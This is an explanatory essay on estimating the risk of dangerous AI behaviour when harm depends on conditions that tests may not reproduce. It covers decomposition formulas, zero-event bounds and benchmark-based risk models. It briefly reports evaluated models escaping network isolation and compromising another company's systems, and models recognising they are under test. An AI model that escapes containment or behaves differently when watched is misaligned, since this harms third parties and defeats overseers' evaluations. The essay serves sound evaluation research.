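# Estimating the risk of dangerous AI behaviour when the danger depends on conditions that tests may not reproduce

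## What is being estimated, and why a clean test can mislead

AI developers, often with help from government institutes and outside firms, test a model before releasing it, partly to learn whether it could do serious harm. The testers ask the model to break into practice computer systems, plan laboratory work, or carry out long jobs as an agent (a model with tools that takes many steps with little supervision), and they count how often something dangerous happens. They want to use this count to forecast how likely harm is in deployment, when people use the model for real work. The forecast goes wrong most easily when the harm depends on a circumstance that the test lacks. An agent with no route to the internet cannot damage a company's servers over the internet, however skilled it is. A thousand uneventful runs in a sealed environment therefore provide little information about a deployment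 in which that route is open.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results on benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test tasks, do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists some things benchmarks may leave out, including the tools, users, permissions and incentives that shape behaviour outside the test. The paper also cautions that such gaps create uncertainty but do not prove that the model has a hidden dangerous capability.

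### The terms

The hazard (H) is the harmful event, or the dangerous performance, whose probability the estimator wants to know. It has to be specific enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it happened, such as "the agent deletes data on another company's server" rather than "the agent misbehaves". Safety engineers use the word differently. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven) gives the definitions in the international standard for medical devices: a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, and harm is the injury or damage itself. Under the standard, a bare live wire is a hazard, whereas H as defined here would be the electric shock.

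A precondition (C) is a circumstance without which the hazard cannot occur, or is much less likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues use a similar idea in their glossary, where they define a capability as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

An evaluation suite is a set of test tasks together with the environment, tools, budget and scoring under which testers run them. The definition includes this set-up because the same tasks can give different results in a different set-up. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, calls for evaluation reports to record the system version, environment, task specification and success criteria. It also calls for them to record the elicitation (testers' efforts to draw out the model's full ability) and the assumptions that connect the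 observed behaviour to a risk.

Fidelity is how closely the agent's behaviour under a test's version of the precondition matches its behaviour under the real one. A crude mock-up of a network therefore has high fidelity if the agent acts on it as it would on a real network. If the agent recognises an expensive replica and acts differently as a result, the replica has low fidelity.

Tail risk is the risk from outcomes so rare that tests of ordinary size usually miss them, even though deployment is large enough to produce them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If a model receives 1,000,000 queries a day, and each has a 10⁻⁶ probability of drawing a harmful output, we should expect an average of one harmful output a day. (The probability of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about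 63%.) A test of 1,000 such queries would find no harmful outputs about 99.9% of the time.

### Capability and frequency

People often run together two questions about a model. Does it have the dangerous capability? And how often will harm occur?

Whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a server is a fact about that model. Capability comes in degrees, but once evaluators fix a threshold, the model either reaches it or does not, so a 10% probability that it does expresses the evaluators' uncertainty. How often the model will damage a server in a year of use is a frequency, and would remain one even if the evaluators knew everything about the model's skills.

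The difference matters even when the averages agree. Suppose there is a 10% chance that model A has a capability that leads it to cause harm in 1% of tasks. Without the capability, it causes no harm. Model B is known to cause harm in 0.1% of tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, the expected number of harms is one for each model. Model A will most likely cause none, but there is a 10% chance that it has the capability and causes about ten. Model B has a 63% chance of causing at least one and almost no chance of causing ten. Five hundred faithful test runs without a harm would make it very unlikely that model A has the capability, since a model with it would have less than a 1% chance of causing no harm in that many runs. The evaluators would learn nothing about model B from the same result, because they already know its rate.

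Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability but cannot establish upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best a model can do. The Singapore Consensus agrees about current tests, stating that they cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

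The rate of a hazard measured in testing can be too high as well as too low, because a suite made up entirely of tempting situations can produce the hazard far more often than deployment will. A run of tests with no hazards puts a statistical ceiling on the rate, but only under the conditions of the test. Proof that a system can complete a task doesn't establish the rate either. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, such proof gives little information about when the system will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment permits the harmful consequence.

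### Splitting the probability

The precondition enters the estimate through an identity from elementary probability:

P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not C) × P(H | not C)

P(H | C) is the probability of the hazard on a task in which the precondition holds, and P(H | not C) is the probability on a task in which it does not. The identity is true of any hazard and any precondition. When the hazard cannot occur without the precondition, the second product is zero and the rest shortens to

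P(H) = πθ

where π is the precondition frequency, the share of deployment tasks in which C holds, and θ is the conditional rate, P(H | C). Makers of medical devices use much the same decomposition. Outsourced Pharma (2021) describes how an annex to ISO 14971 writes the probability of harm as the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, multiplied by the probability that the situation then leads to harm.

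The short form is safe to use only if the hazard cannot occur without the precondition C. Suppose that C holds in 1% of tasks and that the hazard is a hundred times less likely without it. Tasks with the precondition then contribute 0.01θ to the total risk, and tasks without it contribute 0.99 × θ/100, or 0.0099θ. These contributions are almost equal, so an estimate that leaves out the second would be about half the true risk.

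The identity also shows how a clean test can mislead. A test suite in which C never holds measures only P(H | not C). If the hazard needs the precondition, that probability is zero for every model, safe or dangerous, so a clean result cannot help testers tell the two apart.

### Five kinds of precondition

Preconditions differ in what a tester would have to supply in order to reproduce them. Five kinds cover most cases.

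Access means the tools, permissions and network connections available to a model. In an older example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. A team called Project Naptime then put the same model, unchanged, inside better scaffolding, the surrounding software through which a model uses tools. It exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when the team allowed several.

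Some harms also require a skilled or malicious user. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a project in which researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. The project needed expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A novice with the same models but no laboratory would have had only untested genome sequences. A test with novices therefore doesn't show what experts could do with the model, or vice versa.

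Scale covers the number of attempts and the computing budget. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When they took one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 replies per request, and less safe beyond that. These percentages depend heavily on the automated judge that marked the replies. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer after 10,000 replies each, even if every reply were harmless.

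A fourth kind of precondition is that the model takes the situation to be real. Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are, or may be, under test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The Singapore Consensus cites Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which observed that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often stated this recognition during its tests. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A tester cannot supply a model's belief that the situation is real as directly as a network cable, and measuring that belief is a separate subject.

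The last kind is the state of the model. Before release, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are public, and retrain it until the refusals disappear. A test of the released model then examines a different version from the one that would do the harm. To reduce the difference, some evaluators test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the refusals, or make small changes to the model's parameters, as Bengio and colleagues describe in the Singapore Consensus.

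Real cases combine different kinds of precondition. Better tools raised the Naptime result from 5% to 71%, and extra attempts raised it to 100%. A precondition with several parts is met only when all of them are met at the same time.

### Absent, at the wrong frequency, or imitated

A suite can fall short on a precondition in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

If the precondition C is absent from the test suite, the testers have to change the suite, because more runs of the same one would only measure P(H | not C) again.

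The condition may occur at a different frequency in tests than in deployment. For example, an open network path might appear in one test run in a thousand but in one deployment task in a hundred. The test runs that have it are still good evidence about θ, however few they are. The suite's overall hazard rate is a poor estimate of P(H) because it averages over the wrong mixture of runs with and without the condition, but someone who knows both frequencies can correct for that.

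Testers may instead have imitated the condition, with a simulated network, an actor playing the malicious user, or a fictional emergency. They then control how often the condition occurs, but the imitation may not be realistic enough. For the gravest hazards there may be no alternative. CSIS observes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and thinks that, after recent containment failures, they should not try to.

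All of this assumes that the testers know whether the precondition held. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, with reduced safeguards, under controls meant to isolate the models from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. The evaluations were designed on the false assumption that the models had no network access.

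The mistake can also be mundane. OpenAI has described exercises at Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, where a misconfigured environment let models reach the public internet although the testers intended to isolate them. An estimator should therefore check the logs to establish in which runs C held, because the design document records only what the testers meant to happen.

### A running example

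In this invented example, a company is about to give an agent 1,000 tasks. The hazard is a damaging action on an outside system, meaning one that belongs to someone else. The precondition has two parts: a network path to outside systems is open, and the agent cannot complete the task by means the company permits. Both parts hold in 1% of the tasks, which the company takes to mean exactly ten. It assumes at first that the hazard never occurs in the other 990, so the short form πθ applies with π = 0.01. The conditional rate θ is unknown. The company wants to know how many damaging actions to expect and how likely at least one is.

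The results come from three evaluation suites. The sandbox suite ran the agent on ordinary tasks inside a closed computing environment. In a handful of those runs, a path happened to be open while the task was impossible by permitted means. Every run in the simulated suite had an impossible task and an imitation of an open network. The live suite used a real open path and a task that really was impossible, and it is small because such runs are costly and dangerous.

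| Suite | Runs | Runs with the precondition | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 3,000 | 3, real | 0 |
| Simulated | 400 | 400, imitated | 2 |
| Live | 40 | 40, real | 2 |

A manager who read only the sandbox row would see three test runs for every deployment task and no bad results. But under the company's own assumption, the hazard could not have occurred in 2,997 of those runs.

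## Breaking the hazard into conditions and rates

The formula P(H) = πθ has two factors, and an estimator will usually want to split them further, because the evidence for their parts sits in different places. For π in the running example, network records can settle whether a path was open, but someone has to read the tasks to judge whether they were impossible by permitted means. The conditional rate θ has parts too: the agent may or may not try something damaging, and the attempt may or may not work. As a chain, this becomes

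P(H) = P(path open) × P(task impossible | path open) × P(attempt | both) × P(damage | attempt and both)

Each factor is the probability of one event given all the events before it, so the equation holds whether or not the events are independent. Suppose the company finds that 50 of its 1,000 tasks have an open path, and that 10 of those 50 cannot be completed by permitted means. The first two factors are then 0.05 and 0.2, and their product is 1%, as before.

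Testers can measure a link that depends only on the model and on a set-up they can build. They need other data for links that depend on customers, attackers or victims.

| Link | What it depends on | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A network path is open | How the company configures the agent | Access records |
| The task is impossible by permitted means | The work people assign | A labelled sample of past tasks |
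| The agent attempts a damaging action | The model and its set-up | Test runs with the precondition forced |
| The attempt does damage | The model's skill and the target's defences | Tests on replicas, plus data about real defences |

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators have little guidance on how to use capability test results in a risk model. The research organisation SaferAI published a detailed attempt at such guidance in December 2025.

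### From benchmark scores to expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps from choosing a scenario to estimating yearly harm. For deliberate misuse, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

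The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues combine every item on their lists of attackers, targets and methods, which gives 560 combinations for cybercrime, then keep a few that are plausible and have precedents. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI worm, but argue that the choice is justified because their forecasts cover only the next 12 months.

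Next, the team works backwards from the harm to the events that must come before it. Three kinds of logical gate join these events. Under an AND gate, every event has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Under an OR gate, any one is enough, and the attacker can try them all. Under a CHOICE gate, any one is still enough, but trying one rules out the others. For example, a thief who smuggles data out through an insider may not dare to use a covert network channel as well. If two independent events have success probabilities of 30% and 20%, an AND gate gives 6%, an OR gate gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%, and a CHOICE gate gives 30% if the attacker picks the better option.

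The third step is to use historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate the risk without AI. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one reviewer and three numbers. There is no such baseline for a hazard like the one in the running example, where the AI agent itself does the damage.

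In the fourth step, the team picks key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI system can do. It uses benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can rerun them. Studies that compare people's performance with and without AI would be more informative, but they cost more and go out of date with each new model.

The method then relies on expert judgement to convert benchmark scores into probabilities of real-world events. Experts look at a benchmark task and suppose that it is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, the probability that a criminal group with that system could write a certain piece of malware. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve from benchmark score to probability. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, then answer again. Each time they give a best guess, the lowest and highest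 plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

The last step uses Monte Carlo simulation to calculate how this uncertainty affects the total. A computer fits a distribution to each estimate, then repeatedly draws one value from each distribution and calculates the resulting risk. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about several factors, those pessimistic estimates are used together. The results give a range for the *average* yearly harm, but not for how much worse a bad year could be. Murray and colleagues expect their totals to be too low where rare catastrophes account for much of the harm.

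### The application to cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics such as gaining initial access and moving through a network.

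They represented each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. Benchmark scores sit at the top, with arrows to the number of attackers, the damage and the success of each step. If s₁, s₂ and so on are successes at the successive steps, the probability of a successful attack is

P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

The experts estimated the probability of success at each step given only success at the previous step and a benchmark level. This simplification is exact if an attacker can succeed at a step only after succeeding at all the earlier ones. Otherwise, it can lose information about how the attacker reached that step.

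The indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI ability. The first was that of the best AI available in October 2025, which they estimated could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was that of a hypothetical system that could reliably solve everything in both.

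In seven of the nine scenarios, the 2025 level of AI raised the estimated yearly loss above the baseline, and the hypothetical system raised it considerably further. The largest increase at the 2025 level was for phishing by amateurs. But neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so this result depends on the estimators' view of what hacking scores imply about writing a convincing email.

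The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. It fell partly because the estimators judged that current AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The rest of the fall looks like an artefact of the estimators often replacing long-tailed baseline estimates with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed.

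No single factor explained the increases in risk across scenarios. Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues compared their contributions using logarithms. If AI doubled the probability of success and quadrupled the number of attacks, risk would rise eightfold, with the doubling accounting for one third of the rise and the quadrupling for two thirds. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

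Most of these figures came from an AI model. Nine human experts, out of 43 whom the team approached, provided the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists and had one human expert check for implausible values.

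For the ransomware scenario, the team had estimates from both human experts and the model. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when quantities are multiplied, so if three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

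It is unclear whether the model's estimates or the human experts' are more accurate. The model sometimes gave a *lower* risk for an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the prompt stated that this system could also solve the easier ones. One expert put a factor at a third of its no-AI baseline, and another gave the same number at every level of AI ability. Nobody has checked either set of estimates against what attackers later did. The close match on probabilities shows that the model can imitate these experts on that kind of question, but not that its estimates are correct.

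### Two lighter schemes

Few evaluators can spend a month of experts' time on one scenario, but the calculation proposed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) can be done in an afternoon. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. This is πθ again, with θ from a benchmark and π from usage data. The paper's review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 79% relied mainly or solely on the proportion of passes and failures.

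Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, with request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0090 |

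The last column follows Yu and colleagues' formula. They print different values for the bottom two rows, 0.0115 and 0.0012, which do not match their own inputs and would wrongly make violence the most frequent problem. With the corrected values, the estimated exposure still differs between categories by a factor of about 800, even though the model refuses more than 80% of requests in every category. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's requests are as hard to refuse as those real users make.

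They extend the idea with a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies several approximate factors. The question is how much a medium-sized platform might pay each year because users trick GPT-4 Turbo into reproducing copyrighted material:

failure rate × share of relevant queries × share of failures that lead to a claim × queries per year × average payout

With their inputs, this is 0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,591, or about $14,000, which they round to $10,000. So a failure rate below 1% can still cost money at scale.

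The weakest input is the share of relevant queries. The formula should use the share that are attempts to trick the model *into infringing copyright*, but Yu and colleagues use the share that look like attempts to trick it into anything. If only one such attempt in 20 concerned copyright, the estimate would fall to about $700. Because this is a Fermi estimate, a reader can see the weak input and replace it.

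*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for measuring three stages of misuse by someone without expertise: what dangerous knowledge a model has, how well it resists repeated attempts to draw out harmful help, and how usable its answers are when it complies. It does not multiply the three measurements together. The team tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology.

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but their resistance scores were 30 points apart on a 100-point scale, so an estimator can't infer a model's score at one stage from its score at another.

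For the final stage, Jin and colleagues report how often the model withholds an answer and, separately, how severe its answers are when it gives them. Severity is scored only on the answers given, so it cannot by itself distinguish a model that answers one dangerous request in a hundred from one that answers all of them. Multiplying severity by the share of requests answered corrects for this, but models that behave differently can then get nearly the same result. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every request with an average severity of 69.6, for a product of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of answers, but the rest had an average severity of 77.1, for a product of 69.0. The two models may still pose quite different risks if serious harm needs an unusually complete answer.

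Keeping the frequency separate also lets an evaluator look for its causes. Claude Opus 4.8 withheld 18% of answers. Written refusals accounted for 1 percentage point, and the other 17 were empty replies, which the team attributes to filters that the provider runs around the model. Its product was 63.9 when the empty replies were counted as harmless and 77.2 when they were assigned average severity. The model looks safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the first figure and more dangerous on the second. Which figure applies depends on whether the filters will be present in deployment.

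FUSE's products are not probabilities of harm. The AI judge's severity scores averaged 18 points higher than those of three human experts, so Jin and colleagues use the judge's scores only to rank models. The framework also has no π, because it starts from a dangerous request and does not estimate how often people make one.

### Estimating how often the precondition holds

Usage logs are the most direct source for π. Evaluators can label a random sample of past tasks by whether the precondition held, then use the proportion where it did as the estimate. Ten cases in 1,000 give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. P(H) is proportional to π, so an estimate of π that is twice the true value doubles the estimated risk.

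Labelling errors can greatly distort the estimated share of tasks that meet a condition when the condition is rare. Suppose the true share is 1%, and an automated labeller catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 2% of the other tasks. It will flag 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9% of all tasks, nearly three times the true share. Someone who has measured both rates against human labels can correct the estimate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate: (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 1%.

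Logs also cover only past use. The release the company is assessing may itself raise π, because people give a more capable agent harder tasks and wider permissions. Some preconditions, such as a user's skill, also leave little trace in logs. Outsiders have less data. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers publish little about usage, and that researchers often have to reconstruct where models are in use from surveys, public registries and voluntary reports. A public collection like WildChat is a reasonable substitute for logs only if its users resemble the deployment's users.

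Incident records are worse for estimating π because they usually count hazards and miss the occasions when the precondition held and nothing happened. If N is the number of tasks and r is the probability that somebody reports a hazard, we should expect Nπθr reports. With three reports from a million tasks and θ at 5%, π is about 0.06% if people report one hazard in ten, and about 0.012% if they report half. Ziosi and colleagues note that the main AI incident databases depend on voluntary contributions, so any value for r is close to a guess. The number of reports per task already includes the effect of θ, so anyone who treats it as π and multiplies by θ counts θ twice.

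When there are no records, estimates have to come from expert judgement. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that experts tend to report the single most likely value, which can be far below the average when the range is lopsided. For quantities such as the number of attacks, their method estimates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the lowest value is 10, the most likely 100 and the highest 1,000, the average is 235, more than twice the most likely value. Multiplying most likely values together repeats this error at every link.

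Stated ranges only partly solve the problem, because experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. In the ransomware exercise, some experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's, as they should if the group's answers are reliable. For others, the width of the range was almost unrelated to that distance.

### When the conditions come together

Suppose a hazard needs three conditions, each of which holds in 10% of tasks. If they are independent, all three hold in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of tasks. But suppose the second holds 70% of the time when the first does, and the third holds 70% of the time when the first two do. Then all three hold in 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9% of tasks. In 1,000 tasks, that is 49 dangerous cases instead of one, although each condition is as common as before. The separate frequencies show only that all three conditions hold together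 in between 0 and 10% of tasks.

The running example has the same problem. Suppose 40 of the company's 1,000 tasks are impossible by permitted means. Multiplying the overall shares gives 5% × 4% = 0.2%, or two tasks that meet both parts of the precondition. The real number is ten, perhaps because the company opens a network path mainly for tasks that involve outside systems, which are also the tasks that most often fail for lack of permission. An estimator who had only the two totals would estimate the risk at a fifth of its true level.

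A risk model can sometimes include a shared cause directly. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a node for something like an attacker's skill, with arrows to every step it affects. Their own model leaves out other dependencies, such as a higher chance of success attracting more attackers. They also point out that a failure by testers to draw out an AI model's full ability would affect every scenario at once. Every factor based on its benchmark scores would then be wrong in the same direction, so adding more steps would not average out the error.

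### Do long chains make risks look too small?

Multiplying ten steps at 80% each gives about 11%. Anyone who wants a small number can get one by adding steps, without making any estimate that looks unreasonable. Some forecasters call this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to say 99%, so each extra step lowers the result. A detailed chain also describes only one way for the harm to happen, and there may be others. Murray and colleagues accept much of this, observing that modelling specific pathways will miss possibilities that an expert judging the overall outcome might have allowed for.

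Careful conditional estimates remove part of the bias. Suppose half of all attackers are novices who succeed at each step 10% of the time, and half are experts who succeed 90% of the time. The average success rate is 50% per step, and multiplying that over five steps gives 3%. But an attacker who has passed the first step is probably an expert, so the probability of passing the second is 82%, and it rises further with each success. The correct probability of passing all five is about 30%. People find this hard to estimate in their heads because they have to imagine that the early steps succeeded and work out what sort of attacker was likely to get that far.

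Alternative routes raise the overall probability. If five independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, there is a 23% chance that at least one works. Bayesian networks can also include a "leak" term, the combined probability of all unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues recognise its importance but set it to zero for simplicity, so their totals cover only the pathways they included. Of all their simplifications, this one most clearly biases the result downwards.

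The best protection is to also estimate the overall risk directly, preferably with people who have not seen the chain and so cannot anchor on it. If the two estimates differ widely, the analysts should look for a missing route or a misjudged step, because averaging the numbers would hide the disagreement. It also makes sense to stop splitting when a further split would bring in no new data. Murray and colleagues leave a step whole when they have records of how often it succeeds but not of how it succeeds.

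The company in the running example can make this check on θ. Suppose its engineers judge that the agent will attempt something damaging in 10% of tasks with the precondition, and that 10% of attempts will do damage. Their chain gives θ = 1%. But in the live suite, which tests both links together, the agent took two damaging actions in 40 runs. If θ were 1%, two or more would occur only about 6% of the time. The engineers could still be right, but the company has good reason to reread the logs of those two runs before trusting the chain.

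## Interpreting a test that found nothing

The sandbox suite in the running example produced no damaging actions in 3,000 runs. A result like this limits how high the rate of such actions can plausibly be, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

### The upper bound on a rate

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of producing the hazard, and that the trials are independent. The probability of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is

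p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. The paper was addressed to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality in their series of operations. The shortcut is inaccurate when there are very few trials. After three clean trials it gives 100%, while the exact bound is 63%.

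The bound applies only to the kind of trial that the testers sampled. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for evaluating AI, reports such a bound well. An evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, so the paper gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate and warns that the limit does not cover other classes of component.

Readers can also easily mistake the bound for a best estimate. After three clean trials, someone who initially thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should expect a rate of 20%. Someone who started with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming little, should expect 12.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such "noninformative" priors can give conflicting results, and recommends using whatever real information is available.

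*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out a further problem with upper bounds, which arises when an estimator multiplies them. Suppose two links in a chain have each had 100 clean trials. Each link has a 95% upper bound of about 3%, and the product of the bounds is 0.09%. But if the estimator treated all rates as equally likely for both links before the trials, the probability that the true product exceeds 0.09% is less than 1%, not 5%. It is better to use the full probability distribution for each link in the calculation and take the upper bound at the end.

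### Counting only the relevant trials

For the sandbox suite, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the rate of damaging actions. This seems to mean that the company should expect at most about one damaging action in its 1,000 tasks.

However, the precondition held in only three of the runs, and the other 2,997 would have been clean whatever the value of θ. The probability of the whole result is therefore 1^2,997 × (1 − θ)^3 = (1 − θ)^3. The correct n is 3, and the upper bound on θ is 63%. Multiplying by π = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.63% per task, or 6.3 expected events.

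| Clean runs with the precondition | Upper bound on θ | Upper bound on πθ | Expected events in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 10 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.63% | 6.3 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.095% | 0.95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.010% | 0.10 |

The company would learn nothing about θ from a test with no relevant runs. The limit of ten events in the first row comes entirely from the number of tasks in which the precondition holds.

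The third row shows that the simple calculation would have worked if the sandbox tasks had matched the deployment tasks. The precondition would then have held in about 1% of the sandbox tasks, or 30 runs, and the bound would have been close to one event. The simple calculation was too optimistic because the precondition was ten times rarer in the sandbox than in deployment.

A trial can also be uninformative because the model never got as far as a dangerous choice. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents that operate smartphones. The study used 700 moments when the next tap could be unsafe, such as a screen that requires a paid subscription when the user has only asked to download a song. It recorded whether the agent acted safely (for example, by asking the user first), acted unsafely, or did nothing relevant.

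| Agent | Unsafe | Nothing relevant | Unsafe, as a share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 34.2% | 12% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 9.5% | 71.5% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% | 27.6% | 14% |

AutoGLM looks slightly safer than Gemini if we count only unsafe actions. But it usually failed to do anything relevant, and when it did act, it acted unsafely 33% of the time. Which rate to use depends on the forecast. If the company will deploy this exact agent on similar screens, the overall rate of 9.5% is the relevant one, because the agent's incompetence will protect users in deployment too. If a more competent version is coming, 33% is a better guide, though still a rough one, since the screens AutoGLM could handle may not be typical of the rest.

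Long tests have the same problem when a model gets stuck early. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a practice network for attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking operational technology.

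### How many clean trials are enough?

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how large a test must be before a clean result supports a claim of safety. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The calculation is based on the probability that a model with harm rate p would pass all n trials, which is (1 − p)^n.

| True harm rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
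|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Seven of the eight are large enough to catch a harm rate of 1% by this standard, but none is large enough to catch a rate of 0.1%. This standard is based on the chance that a model with a given harm rate passes the test, which differs from the chance that a model has that rate given that it passed. The second chance also depends on how plausible the rate was before the test.

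Kaur argues that the size of the test should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the evaluators think an unacceptable rate and an acceptable rate are equally likely, and that deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Before deploying, they need a result at least 100 times as likely under the acceptable rate as under the unacceptable one. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate, this takes 915 clean prompts for an unacceptable rate of 1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. If the acceptable rate were zero, 459 would be enough for the 1% case.

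Kaur uses the same comparison to defend benchmarks against the charge that they are worthless. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. Even one harmful answer would favour the lower rate, since we would expect about five at the higher one. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harms are rarer, being only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

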